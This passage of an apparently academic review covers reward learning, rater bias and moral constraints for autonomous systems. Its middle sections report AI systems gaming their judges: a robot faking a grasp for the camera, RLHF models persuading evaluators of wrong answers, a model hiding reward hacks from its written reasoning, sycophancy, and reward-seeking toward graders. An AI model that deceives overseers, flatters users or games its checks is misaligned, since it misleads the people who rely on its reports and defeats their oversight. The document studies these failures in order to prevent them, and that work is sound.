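Another run could replace the raters with a program that follows the codebook but makes random mistakes as often as the raters contradict themselves. If a policy trained on the program's answers also avoided steering left, the raters' moral views would not be needed to explain the result. To test for omission bias, the researchers could show the raters scenes in which the car is already steering left and will continue unless the system intervenes. If the raters favour inaction, they should now prefer that the car steer left.

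Some details of the training make overfitting plausible. Mbrice and colleagues had already cut the reward model's updates from one every 10 training rounds to one every 50 because the model was overfitting. At the lower rate, two million steps allow about 19 updates on 32 comparisons each, or roughly 600 comparisons in total. Gao and colleagues found that language reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, although a choice among three manoeuvres may need less data. Both explanations could be partly right, since raters can be biased and also give too few answers.

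The experiment shows that replacing most of a working reward with one learned from two people changed the policy drastically. The run without raters makes it unlikely that the network was too small or the algorithm broken. The experiment can't show whether the damage came from the raters' values or from a learned reward that fit those values poorly.

### Hand-written rewards and more capable agents

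An experimenter who writes a flawed reward by hand knows exactly what is wrong with it. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing a video game. They paired each flawed reward with a true one, trained policies of increasing size on the flawed reward, and tracked the policies' scores on both.

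In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaced journey time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to keep their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress. A human rater who could see only the motorway would probably have approved of the larger networks' behaviour.

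In the pandemic task, the proxy included public health and the economy but omitted political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but people would have had to accept strict rules with little visible reason for them.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of them, three in traffic and one in the pandemic, it fell suddenly, because at a certain network size the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. A developer who tested only smaller networks and extrapolated would have missed the sudden fall.

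The fifth case, insulin, is a doubtful example of failure. The proxy was the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. At the prices in the paper, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who struggles to pay, for whom cost might come first, but many other patients would prefer the proxy.

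The kind of error in a proxy seems to have affected whether it lowered the true reward as networks grew. Of the four proxies that included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, only one lowered it. Of the five that measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the road, four did. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a developer should worry at least as much about what the raters can see as about exactly how they weigh it.

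In the video game, under-penalising jerky movement did not lower the true reward as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. Finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward in the traffic task while leaving the proxy about the same, and more frequent infection testing slightly lowered the true reward in the pandemic task. With one exception, the proxies tested were positively correlated with the true rewards, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have seen little cause for concern.

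Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Random guessing would rank a good and a bad policy correctly half the time. Every detector they tried did so less than 60% of the time on at least one task.

The reweighting formula can also produce a sudden change, but only in a behaviour that the base policy already shows occasionally. In the traffic task, by contrast, the small networks had learned to merge, and only the larger ones learned to stop, which earned a higher reward. How often a small policy misbehaves may therefore be a poor guide to what a larger one will learn to do. The experiments can't show how often real raters would produce such rewards, because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

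### Language models that prefer inaction

Some driving researchers already use AI models in place of human raters, so a reward can pick up a bias from those models even if no person holds it. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), the journal version of the preprint mentioned earlier, compared several language models with people. In the first experiment, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models endorsed inaction in the dilemmas more often than the people did.

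In the group problems, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action but 99.25% of the time when it required none, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose it about half the time whether or not it required action.

Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found that language models also tended to answer no however a question was worded. Suppose you hate your job but it helps many people. Someone who prefers inaction answers no to "Do you quit?" and yes to "Do you stay?". A model that answers no to both is in effect advising you neither to quit nor to stay. On everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum, rewording the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and those of the four models by averages of between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

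This complicates the deer test by Lee and colleagues, in which "no" means inaction in both versions. A model that merely tends to write "no" gets the same result as one that prefers inaction. The test also needs versions in which "yes" means inaction.

Much of the preference for "no" may have little to do with morality. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten newer models 1.35 million times, varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the strongest possible. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and its being printed last for 0.21. With neutral labels such as A and B, the model had no clear preference for rejecting a proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no yes-no bias in the usual test, but with neutral labels it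 had a pull of 0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed.

Presentation also mattered in other experiments. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

A developer who uses a language model as a rater can deal with part of this by shuffling the options. If the model favours whichever trajectory comes last, shuffling turns that preference into noise, which more comparisons will average out. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for inaction, because staying in lane is the same choice wherever it appears in the list. Developers can also let the model write out its decision in its own words and have another model classify it. When Huang did this, two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored.

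Changing the instructions can improve the results or make them worse. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step cut the average rate of double noes from 30% to 14%, and asking them to state a moral principle first cut it to 21%. Telling them to argue against their first answer raised it to 40%, and asking them to imagine the same case with the default reversed raised it to 57%. The two instructions that helped also increased the rate of double yeses, from 6% to 14% and 11%, so some of the improvement was a switch from always refusing to act to always acting.

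Not all models prefer inaction. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models a thousand times each whether to divert the runaway trolley. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. A team that switched its rater from one model to the other could reverse what its car learned about swerving.

### Did fine-tuning cause the bias?

To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. Two other versions had neither bias: the pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

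A pretrained model that didn't understand it was supposed to answer would choose each option about equally often and look unbiased, so its result alone would be weak evidence. Centaur's result is stronger evidence because it had learned to answer questions of this kind and still lacked the biases, so fine-tuning doesn't produce them automatically. What the model learned during fine-tuning seems to matter.

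This doesn't show that the raters passed on their own omission bias. People who rate a chatbot's answers mostly judge whether they are helpful, polite and safe, and seldom rate answers to moral dilemmas. They may have rewarded caution in general, which the model then applied to such dilemmas. Chatbots are also usually trained on both example answers and preferences, and either stage could have produced the bias. Lee and colleagues suggest testing the same model after each stage as a next step, which would help to identify the cause.

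The bias may also have existed in some form before fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and chance on cognitive biases in general. They trace the biases mainly to pretraining and only secondarily to fine-tuning. This need not contradict Cheung and colleagues, because under the reweighting formula fine-tuning can make a rare tendency of the base policy common. If that happened here, the pretrained Llama would have a slight preference for inaction that a larger test could detect.

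Several other findings fit this picture but don't establish a cause, since none of the comparisons follows a single model through training. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of ten models put avoiding direct harm before reducing total harm. All ten had already been fine-tuned, and the study counted a refusal to answer as inaction. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that models' choices in crash dilemmas tended to match people's preferences but were more rigid. Strong optimisation on people's preferences would have that effect. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) likewise describes four heavily preference-trained models that gave firm and similar answers even to ambiguous questions.

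A more direct intervention shows how far the effects of a training signal can extend. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on calculated choices in simple economic games, such as whether to cooperate with a stranger. One copy learned to maximise its own payoff, and another also learned to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The researchers then asked both copies about driverless cars.

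Both copies endorsed saving the greater number. But the self-interested copy, much like Bonnefon's survey participants, was less willing to buy a car that would do so when family members were on board. The other copy's answers didn't depend on who was in the car. The original GPT-4o consistently put others before itself. The training examples contained no crashes, so a developer can't find every effect of a training signal by testing only situations like those in the data.

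### Which links the studies test

| Study | Flaw in people's judgements | Same flaw in the learned reward | Change in the system's behaviour | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mbrice and colleagues | Asserted, with no tally of choices | Inferred from the policy | Measured against a policy trained without raters | Assumed, since the scenarios were lists of numbers |
| Pan and colleagues | No raters | Written in by hand | Measured as networks grew | Measured in simulation |
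| Cheung and colleagues | Measured in survey participants, not in the models' raters | Assumed | Measured between versions of one model | Assumed |
| Lu and colleagues | No raters | No reward model | Measured against the original model | Assumed |

All four studies provide evidence that changing the training signal, the size of the network or the kind of fine-tuning changes what a system does or recommends. None measures the same moral error both in a group of raters and in a reward model fitted to their answers. Mbrice and colleagues could fill much of that gap without training another policy by publishing the two raters' choices alongside the reward model's predictions for comparisons that were not used to train it.

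## When the system learns to satisfy the judge

A reward model can predict its raters' answers perfectly and still train a system to do the wrong thing, if the system can affect what the raters see. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked better. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't.

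The raters approved what looked like a grasp, so a reward model that predicts their approval is accurate about their judgement. Training increased approval without making the robot better at grasping. In the earlier example of the car and the wall, the raters also saw only part of the scene, but their diagram left out the passenger regardless of what the car did. Here, the robot's movements changed what the raters saw, so training could select movements that made failure look like success.

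### Telling it apart from other failures

A developer can locate the fault by showing the raters the trained system's behaviour from the same view as before. If they reject it, the reward model predicted their judgement wrongly. That is probably what happened with the robot that opened the wrong drawer, since anyone watching could see which drawer had opened. If they approve, the developer can show them everything that happened. Raters who then withdraw their approval had misjudged the behaviour because the original view left something out. Raters who still approve have a real preference, though the developer may consider it a bias, such as a dislike of steering at people.

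Approval can also rise for good reasons while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose raters give a car a low score for creeping out of a side road, then raise it when they learn that a hedge blocks the car's view of the traffic. The system should learn from the higher score, because the raters would stand by it.

The remedies differ as well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe the method used to train the robot hand in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They kept collecting comparisons throughout training, which stopped policies from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This corrects a reward model that predicts its raters' judgements wrongly, but more ratings from the same camera angle would only have confirmed the fake grasp. OpenAI solved that problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

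In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds and raters typically took three to five seconds to answer. If raters said they could not compare two clips, the researchers left that pair out of the data. This rule does not penalise the policy for a movement that completely hides the outcome.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards when the policy has more information than its raters. They assume that raters use what they can see to form a belief about what happened, then prefer the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief.

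Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway. Its sensors cover the next lane, where a motorcyclist may be approaching from behind, but the raters see only footage from the front camera. The car can pull out at once, or it can drop back until anything behind it has passed and the raters can see it, and then overtake. The first two columns of numbers give the values that raters would assign if they saw everything.

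| Manoeuvre | Lane clear | Motorcyclist approaching | Value judged from the front camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull out at once | 3 | −10 | 3 − 13q |
| Drop back first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the front camera, pulling out looks the same whether or not a motorcyclist had to brake hard. If the raters think there is a chance q that a motorcyclist was there, they score the manoeuvre at 3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q. A good driver would pull out when the lane is clear and drop back when it isn't. The car can't learn to do this from the ratings, whatever q is, because each manoeuvre gets the same score in both situations.

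If q is 5%, pulling out scores 2.35 and dropping back scores 1, so training favours pulling out even when the car's sensors detect a motorcyclist. If the base policy pulled out in 10% of such cases, the reweighting formula raises that rate to 30% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 3. Raters with a full view would have cut the rate to about two in a million at β = 1. This can happen even if the raters aren't naive, since 5% could be exactly how often a motorcyclist is there.

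More suspicious raters cause a different problem. If q is 20%, pulling out scores only 0.4, and the car learns to drop back even when its sensors show an empty lane. The delay lets the raters see that nobody was endangered but doesn't improve safety. The car starts to prefer dropping back once q rises above about 15%.

Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Neither term requires the car to intend anything. They define both by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

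- deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the policy by more on average, and it looks better to them
- overjustification: raters underestimate the policy by less on average, and it is actually worse

They prove that if RLHF prefers some other policy to the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The argument starts from the fact that, for any policy,

average apparent value − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

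The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same view. The result also applies to methods that adjust the policy directly on preference pairs.

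They also simulated a software assistant that could hide error messages from its user. It switched between hiding errors and reporting them at exactly the level of rater suspicion their theory predicted. This result confirms the algebra for a simulated rater who follows the assumed model, but real raters may have inconsistent beliefs about what they couldn't see.

One possible repair is to include the raters' limited view in the model of their choices. In the motorway example, the fitting procedure would then treat the score of 2.35 as an average over a clear lane and an occupied one. But a value of 3 for a clear lane and −10 for cutting up a motorcyclist gives the same average as 2 and 9, so both pairs fit the raters' choices equally well. More front-camera ratings of this manoeuvre can't distinguish the two pairs, but ratings of other clips that show a motorcyclist braking hard in front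 of the car might.

Lang and colleagues tried the repair in four versions of their software examples in which ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck. The repair also requires the developer to know what each rater believes about events out of view. Where the choices determine the values, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors. For a car, it would usually be easier to show the raters the rear camera. If that takes too much of their time, they could see the full view for only some of the clips, as Lang and colleagues also suggest.

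### Wrong answers that people accept

Even judges who have all the evidence may lack the time or skill to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training teaches models to exploit this limitation. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers, then asked new evaluators to judge the models' work before and after RLHF.

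In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

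| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only the problems that both versions got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems the model failed. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

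Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. The evaluators had not become lazier, as they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds).

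Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning itself is therefore probably not what makes mistakes more persuasive. The more likely cause is rewarding answers for looking right, even when they are wrong. The programming result is weaker evidence about learned rewards, because the researchers wrote that reward by hand to imitate how people test programs. The models were also small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

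In April 2025, a related problem appeared in ChatGPT, a commercial chatbot. An update to GPT-4o, then its main model, made it sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

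The standard evaluations before release had looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release was specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether users liked the answers.

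Flattery is not always an example of this failure, because some users want praise and would still want it after thinking it over. But a user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms a false belief would presumably withdraw that approval on learning the truth.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to catch bad behaviour, but training can spoil this check too. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts such as making a program skip a test that it can't pass.

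Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

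If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and acknowledged hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer tracking the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because hacking might have increased with training anyway.

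### Learning what the grader rewards

The robot hand fooled its raters without representing them internally. A large language model can go further, because it may have learned how graders work and what they tend to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, uses the term reward-seeking for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. In one example, a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

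Models can act on such beliefs without writing them down, so the researchers changed the beliefs and measured what happened. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured one style of code (list comprehensions) and OpenAI's leadership favoured another (for-loops). The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

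grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader favours them − share when the grader favours loops

A gap of 100 percentage points means the model always follows the grader, and a negative gap means it tends to follow the leadership. Putting the two in conflict matters because a model given information only about the grader's preferences might follow them as a guide to what users want.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed comparatively flat, so greater obedience alone does not explain the growth.

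The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then complete its task only by using that tool. A late version's decision to keep the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than an early version's did.

To validate the measure, the researchers applied it to a model that others had deliberately trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how strongly the released model sought reward. They do show that a good score on an honesty test can depend on the model's belief that honesty is earning the score. (Models that recognise tests raise a similar difficulty.)

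Reward hacking seems to be declining in the newest language models. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (December 2026) reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the cheating was counted. Google's run shows that a count based on what models write in their reasoning can fall while hacking rises. A check of the finished work would still catch hacks that the models don't mention in their reasoning.

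### How far this carries over to vehicles and robots

The problem of raters' limited view carries over most directly to autonomous systems. It requires only that raters can't see everything the machine's actions affect, and the earliest example involved a simulated robot. A driving policy with no concept of a rater could still learn to pull out in front of motorcyclists if raters couldn't see them.

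The results on persuasion apply less well to cars. A car can't invent statistics, and it influences its raters mainly through how it moves. Smooth driving might still persuade raters, if they take it as a sign that a gap was safe. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had at least three minutes for each judgement and still made mistakes, so raters who spend a few seconds on a clip may do no better.

Google's result applies only to machines that write out their reasoning. Reward-seeking probably requires a model that has learned a good deal about graders, and most driving policies trained on trajectories alone would have no way to learn about them. But general-purpose models are moving into robotics. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) presents Google's model both as a robot controller and as a judge that labels recorded attempts and estimates their progress. A robot built this way could have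 a controller with some knowledge of how its judge works. Argon scored 87% on a test of physical reasoning, but that doesn't show how often it would accept a faked grasp.

Physical systems also have an advantage, because their actions often leave a record that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A simulator stores the position of every vehicle, so a developer can count how often the car forced someone to brake, whether or not the raters could see it. This works only for harms that somebody has thought to count and that the simulator models realistically.

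The same record would allow a direct experiment. Researchers could train one driving policy on ratings of manoeuvres seen from the front camera and another on ratings of the same manoeuvres seen from all sides, then count near misses in front of the car and behind it. If the theory is right, the first policy should have fewer near misses than the base policy in front of the car, but as many or more behind it. The second should have fewer than the base policy in both places.

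## Building duties, constraints and moral uncertainty into the objective

Raters who could see the motorcyclist would have scored pulling out at −10, but a large enough gain could still outweigh that. Many people think some moral requirements can't be outweighed. They would say that a driver may not endanger a motorcyclist to save any amount of time. Engineers can instead limit harm separately from the reward, rank rules in order of importance, or block certain actions outright. Each of these methods still requires someone to make a moral judgement, but the judgement is different for each method.

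### A finite penalty is a price

Suppose a designer penalises hitting a pedestrian by 100 points. A manoeuvre with a 0.5% chance of hitting one then has an expected penalty of 0.5 points, so a car that maximises expected reward will do it for a gain of 0.6. Over 1,000 such manoeuvres, it gains 600 points, loses 500 and hits about five people. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000 points, the car will still accept any risk below 0.06% for the same gain. An infinite penalty fails because every trip carries some risk. Every trip then has an expected reward of minus infinity, so the objective can't rank a careful trip above a reckless one.

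A learned reward also contains trade-offs, but nobody chose them. If 99% of raters prefer a delay to a collision, a Bradley-Terry fit puts the two only 4.6 points apart. A 1% chance of the collision then lowers the expected reward by 0.046 points. An improvement in comfort that just 52% of raters prefer raises it by 0.08, so the car takes the risk.

Speed limits also accept some deaths in exchange for faster journeys, but people have had the chance to debate that trade-off, unlike one that comes out of a fitting procedure.

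### Limits instead of penalties

Constrained optimisation maximises expected reward while keeping expected harm below a limit. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a version for chatbots called Safe RLHF. It fits a separate cost model to judgements of which answer is less safe and to labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe. The labels set the zero point required for the limit, because comparisons give only the differences between costs. Training then maximises the reward, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost below the limit.

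In practice the algorithm multiplies the constrained quantity, such as collision risk, by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the weight while the average of that quantity is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below, so the limit determines the weight. Suppose the limit is an average collision risk of 0.1% per decision, and a manoeuvre carries a risk of 0.5%. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a car with no other risks can do the manoeuvre in one decision out of five, whether it gains 0.4 points or 0.6. With a fixed weight of 100, the manoeuvre's penalty would be 0.5 points, so the car would never do it for 0.4 and always do it for 0.6.

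An average can hide dangerous cases. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. They call this safety compensation. A car trained with a limit on its average cost could make up for near misses outside a school by driving very cautiously on empty roads.

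They propose counting every negative cost as zero, so that safe cases can't make up for unsafe ones. They tested this on a small language model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with the corrected cost reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that is safe in every case may be impossible. It is certainly impossible for a car if "safe" means no chance of harm, so a developer has to decide how much risk a single manoeuvre may carry. The developer also has to decide which road users need a separate limit, because a car could meet a limit on total expected harm by taking great care around other cars and very little around cyclists.

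### Rules in order of rank

When rules are ranked, no gain on a lower rule can make up for a worse violation of a higher one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy ranked its rules. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. The speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and the rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. The measure has to be graded because the car must still choose a trajectory when every option breaks a rule.

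A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. For example, if avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to one's own side of the road, the car will cross a double line to avoid an obstacle. Two rules can also have no order between them, or they can have equal rank. The designer may combine rules of equal rank with weights. As *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains, the ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which all rules have equal rank. A designer can therefore weigh comfort against delay while ranking human safety above both.

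Censi and colleagues tested how much the order matters by giving a car's planner input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. One was travelling the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the extra braking distance made the impact slower. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

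They conclude that engineers should not choose such priorities, and that rules on safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate. They put human safety first and regard every other priority among groups of rules as open to discussion. Many priorities would need discussion, because they estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups.

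Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, also note that nobody has managed to define "harm" for a robot that may meet any situation, that rules can conflict, and that members of a society disagree about which rule should take priority. They recommend combining explicit principles with learning.

One way to do that is to learn the order itself. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, includes an algorithm that starts from a default rulebook and swaps the priorities of groups of rules whenever this improves agreement with people's preferences between trajectories. The result is easier to inspect than a neural network, but it can have the same faults. If the raters dislike steering at anyone, the algorithm may rank staying in lane above protecting pedestrians, and that swap would affect every scene in which the two conflict.

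A strict order also has the opposite fault to a finite penalty, because no saving of time can justify a route that raises the risk of a collision by even one in a billion. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold and counts only the risk above it. Trajectories with risk below the threshold are equally acceptable under that rule, so the choice between them depends on the lower-priority rules.

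The designer must also choose how to measure risk. Suppose the threshold is 5, and a trajectory has a 1% chance of a collision with a cost of 100 and otherwise has a cost of 0.

| Measure of risk | Risk | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost | 1 | Yes |
| Cost that 90% of outcomes do not exceed | 0 | Yes |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes | 10 | No |
| Worst possible cost | 100 | No |

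Wongpiromsarn's results hold for all four measures, so they don't show which one a designer should use. Extra risk below the threshold also carries no penalty. With risk measured by average cost, a trajectory with a risk of 4.9 would rank above one with a risk of 1 if it arrived a second sooner and the two were otherwise tied on the rules.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield stops a system from taking actions that could lead to a safety violation, whatever reward they would earn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield before training starts, using a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds all the states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The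 shield then allows only actions that are sure to keep the system in those states. A shielded car heading for a cliff therefore has to brake while it still has room to stop.

In one test, a simulated car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the one without, which was still crashing at the end of training.

Walls are easy to model because they don't move, but the guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is right. The proof counts any departure from the model as a win for the shield, so a pedestrian who runs faster than the model allows could be hit without contradicting the theorem. A shield also can't help on the bend with the two pedestrians and two cyclists, because no safe action is left. It could have slowed the car before the bend, which would probably do more good than any rule for choosing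 whom to hit.

Engineers can formally specify the distance to a wall, but not everything that people find unacceptable. For the rest they often use a learned filter, which makes mistakes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) examines best-of-N with such a filter, which discards the candidates it classifies as unsafe before the reward model selects one of the rest. The paper uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the selected candidate passes the filter but is unsafe.

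In the simplest simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed by mistake, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe candidates that passed had a lower true reward than the safe ones, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large, so some got very high scores by chance. Picking the highest-scoring candidate that passed gave an unsafe one 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. Picking at random among the candidates that passed kept the unsafe share near 2.5%.

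The effect was much smaller in language models, and it depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues drew up to 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. With one reward model, the share of winning answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4% as N grew. With another, it fell to 6.8%. The filter and the candidates were the same in both runs, so a developer can't establish how safe such a system is by testing the filter alone. (Another language model decided which answers were unsafe, so these figures contain some errors of their own.)

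The theory also covers a planner that draws complete trajectories independently, filters them and drives the one with the highest learned reward. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a trajectory that passes the filter by mistake and has a higher learned reward than any trajectory that passes correctly, a planner that draws 1,000 trajectories will choose a mistaken one 63% of the time.

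### Learning reasons as well as verdicts

A system that learned raters' reasons as well as their choices could distinguish a wish to protect the cyclist from a dislike of steering at anyone. Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a prototype that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge, where it may accidentally push people off or come across people drowning in the river.

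The prototype has a list of rules that link facts to duties, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, don't push them", and an order of priority for when duties conflict. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that the person being in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the rule. It learns how to carry out a rescue through reinforcement learning, while a shield can stop it from pushing anyone. A program played the judge in the experiments, so they don't test what would happen if the judges were people who disagree or make mistakes.

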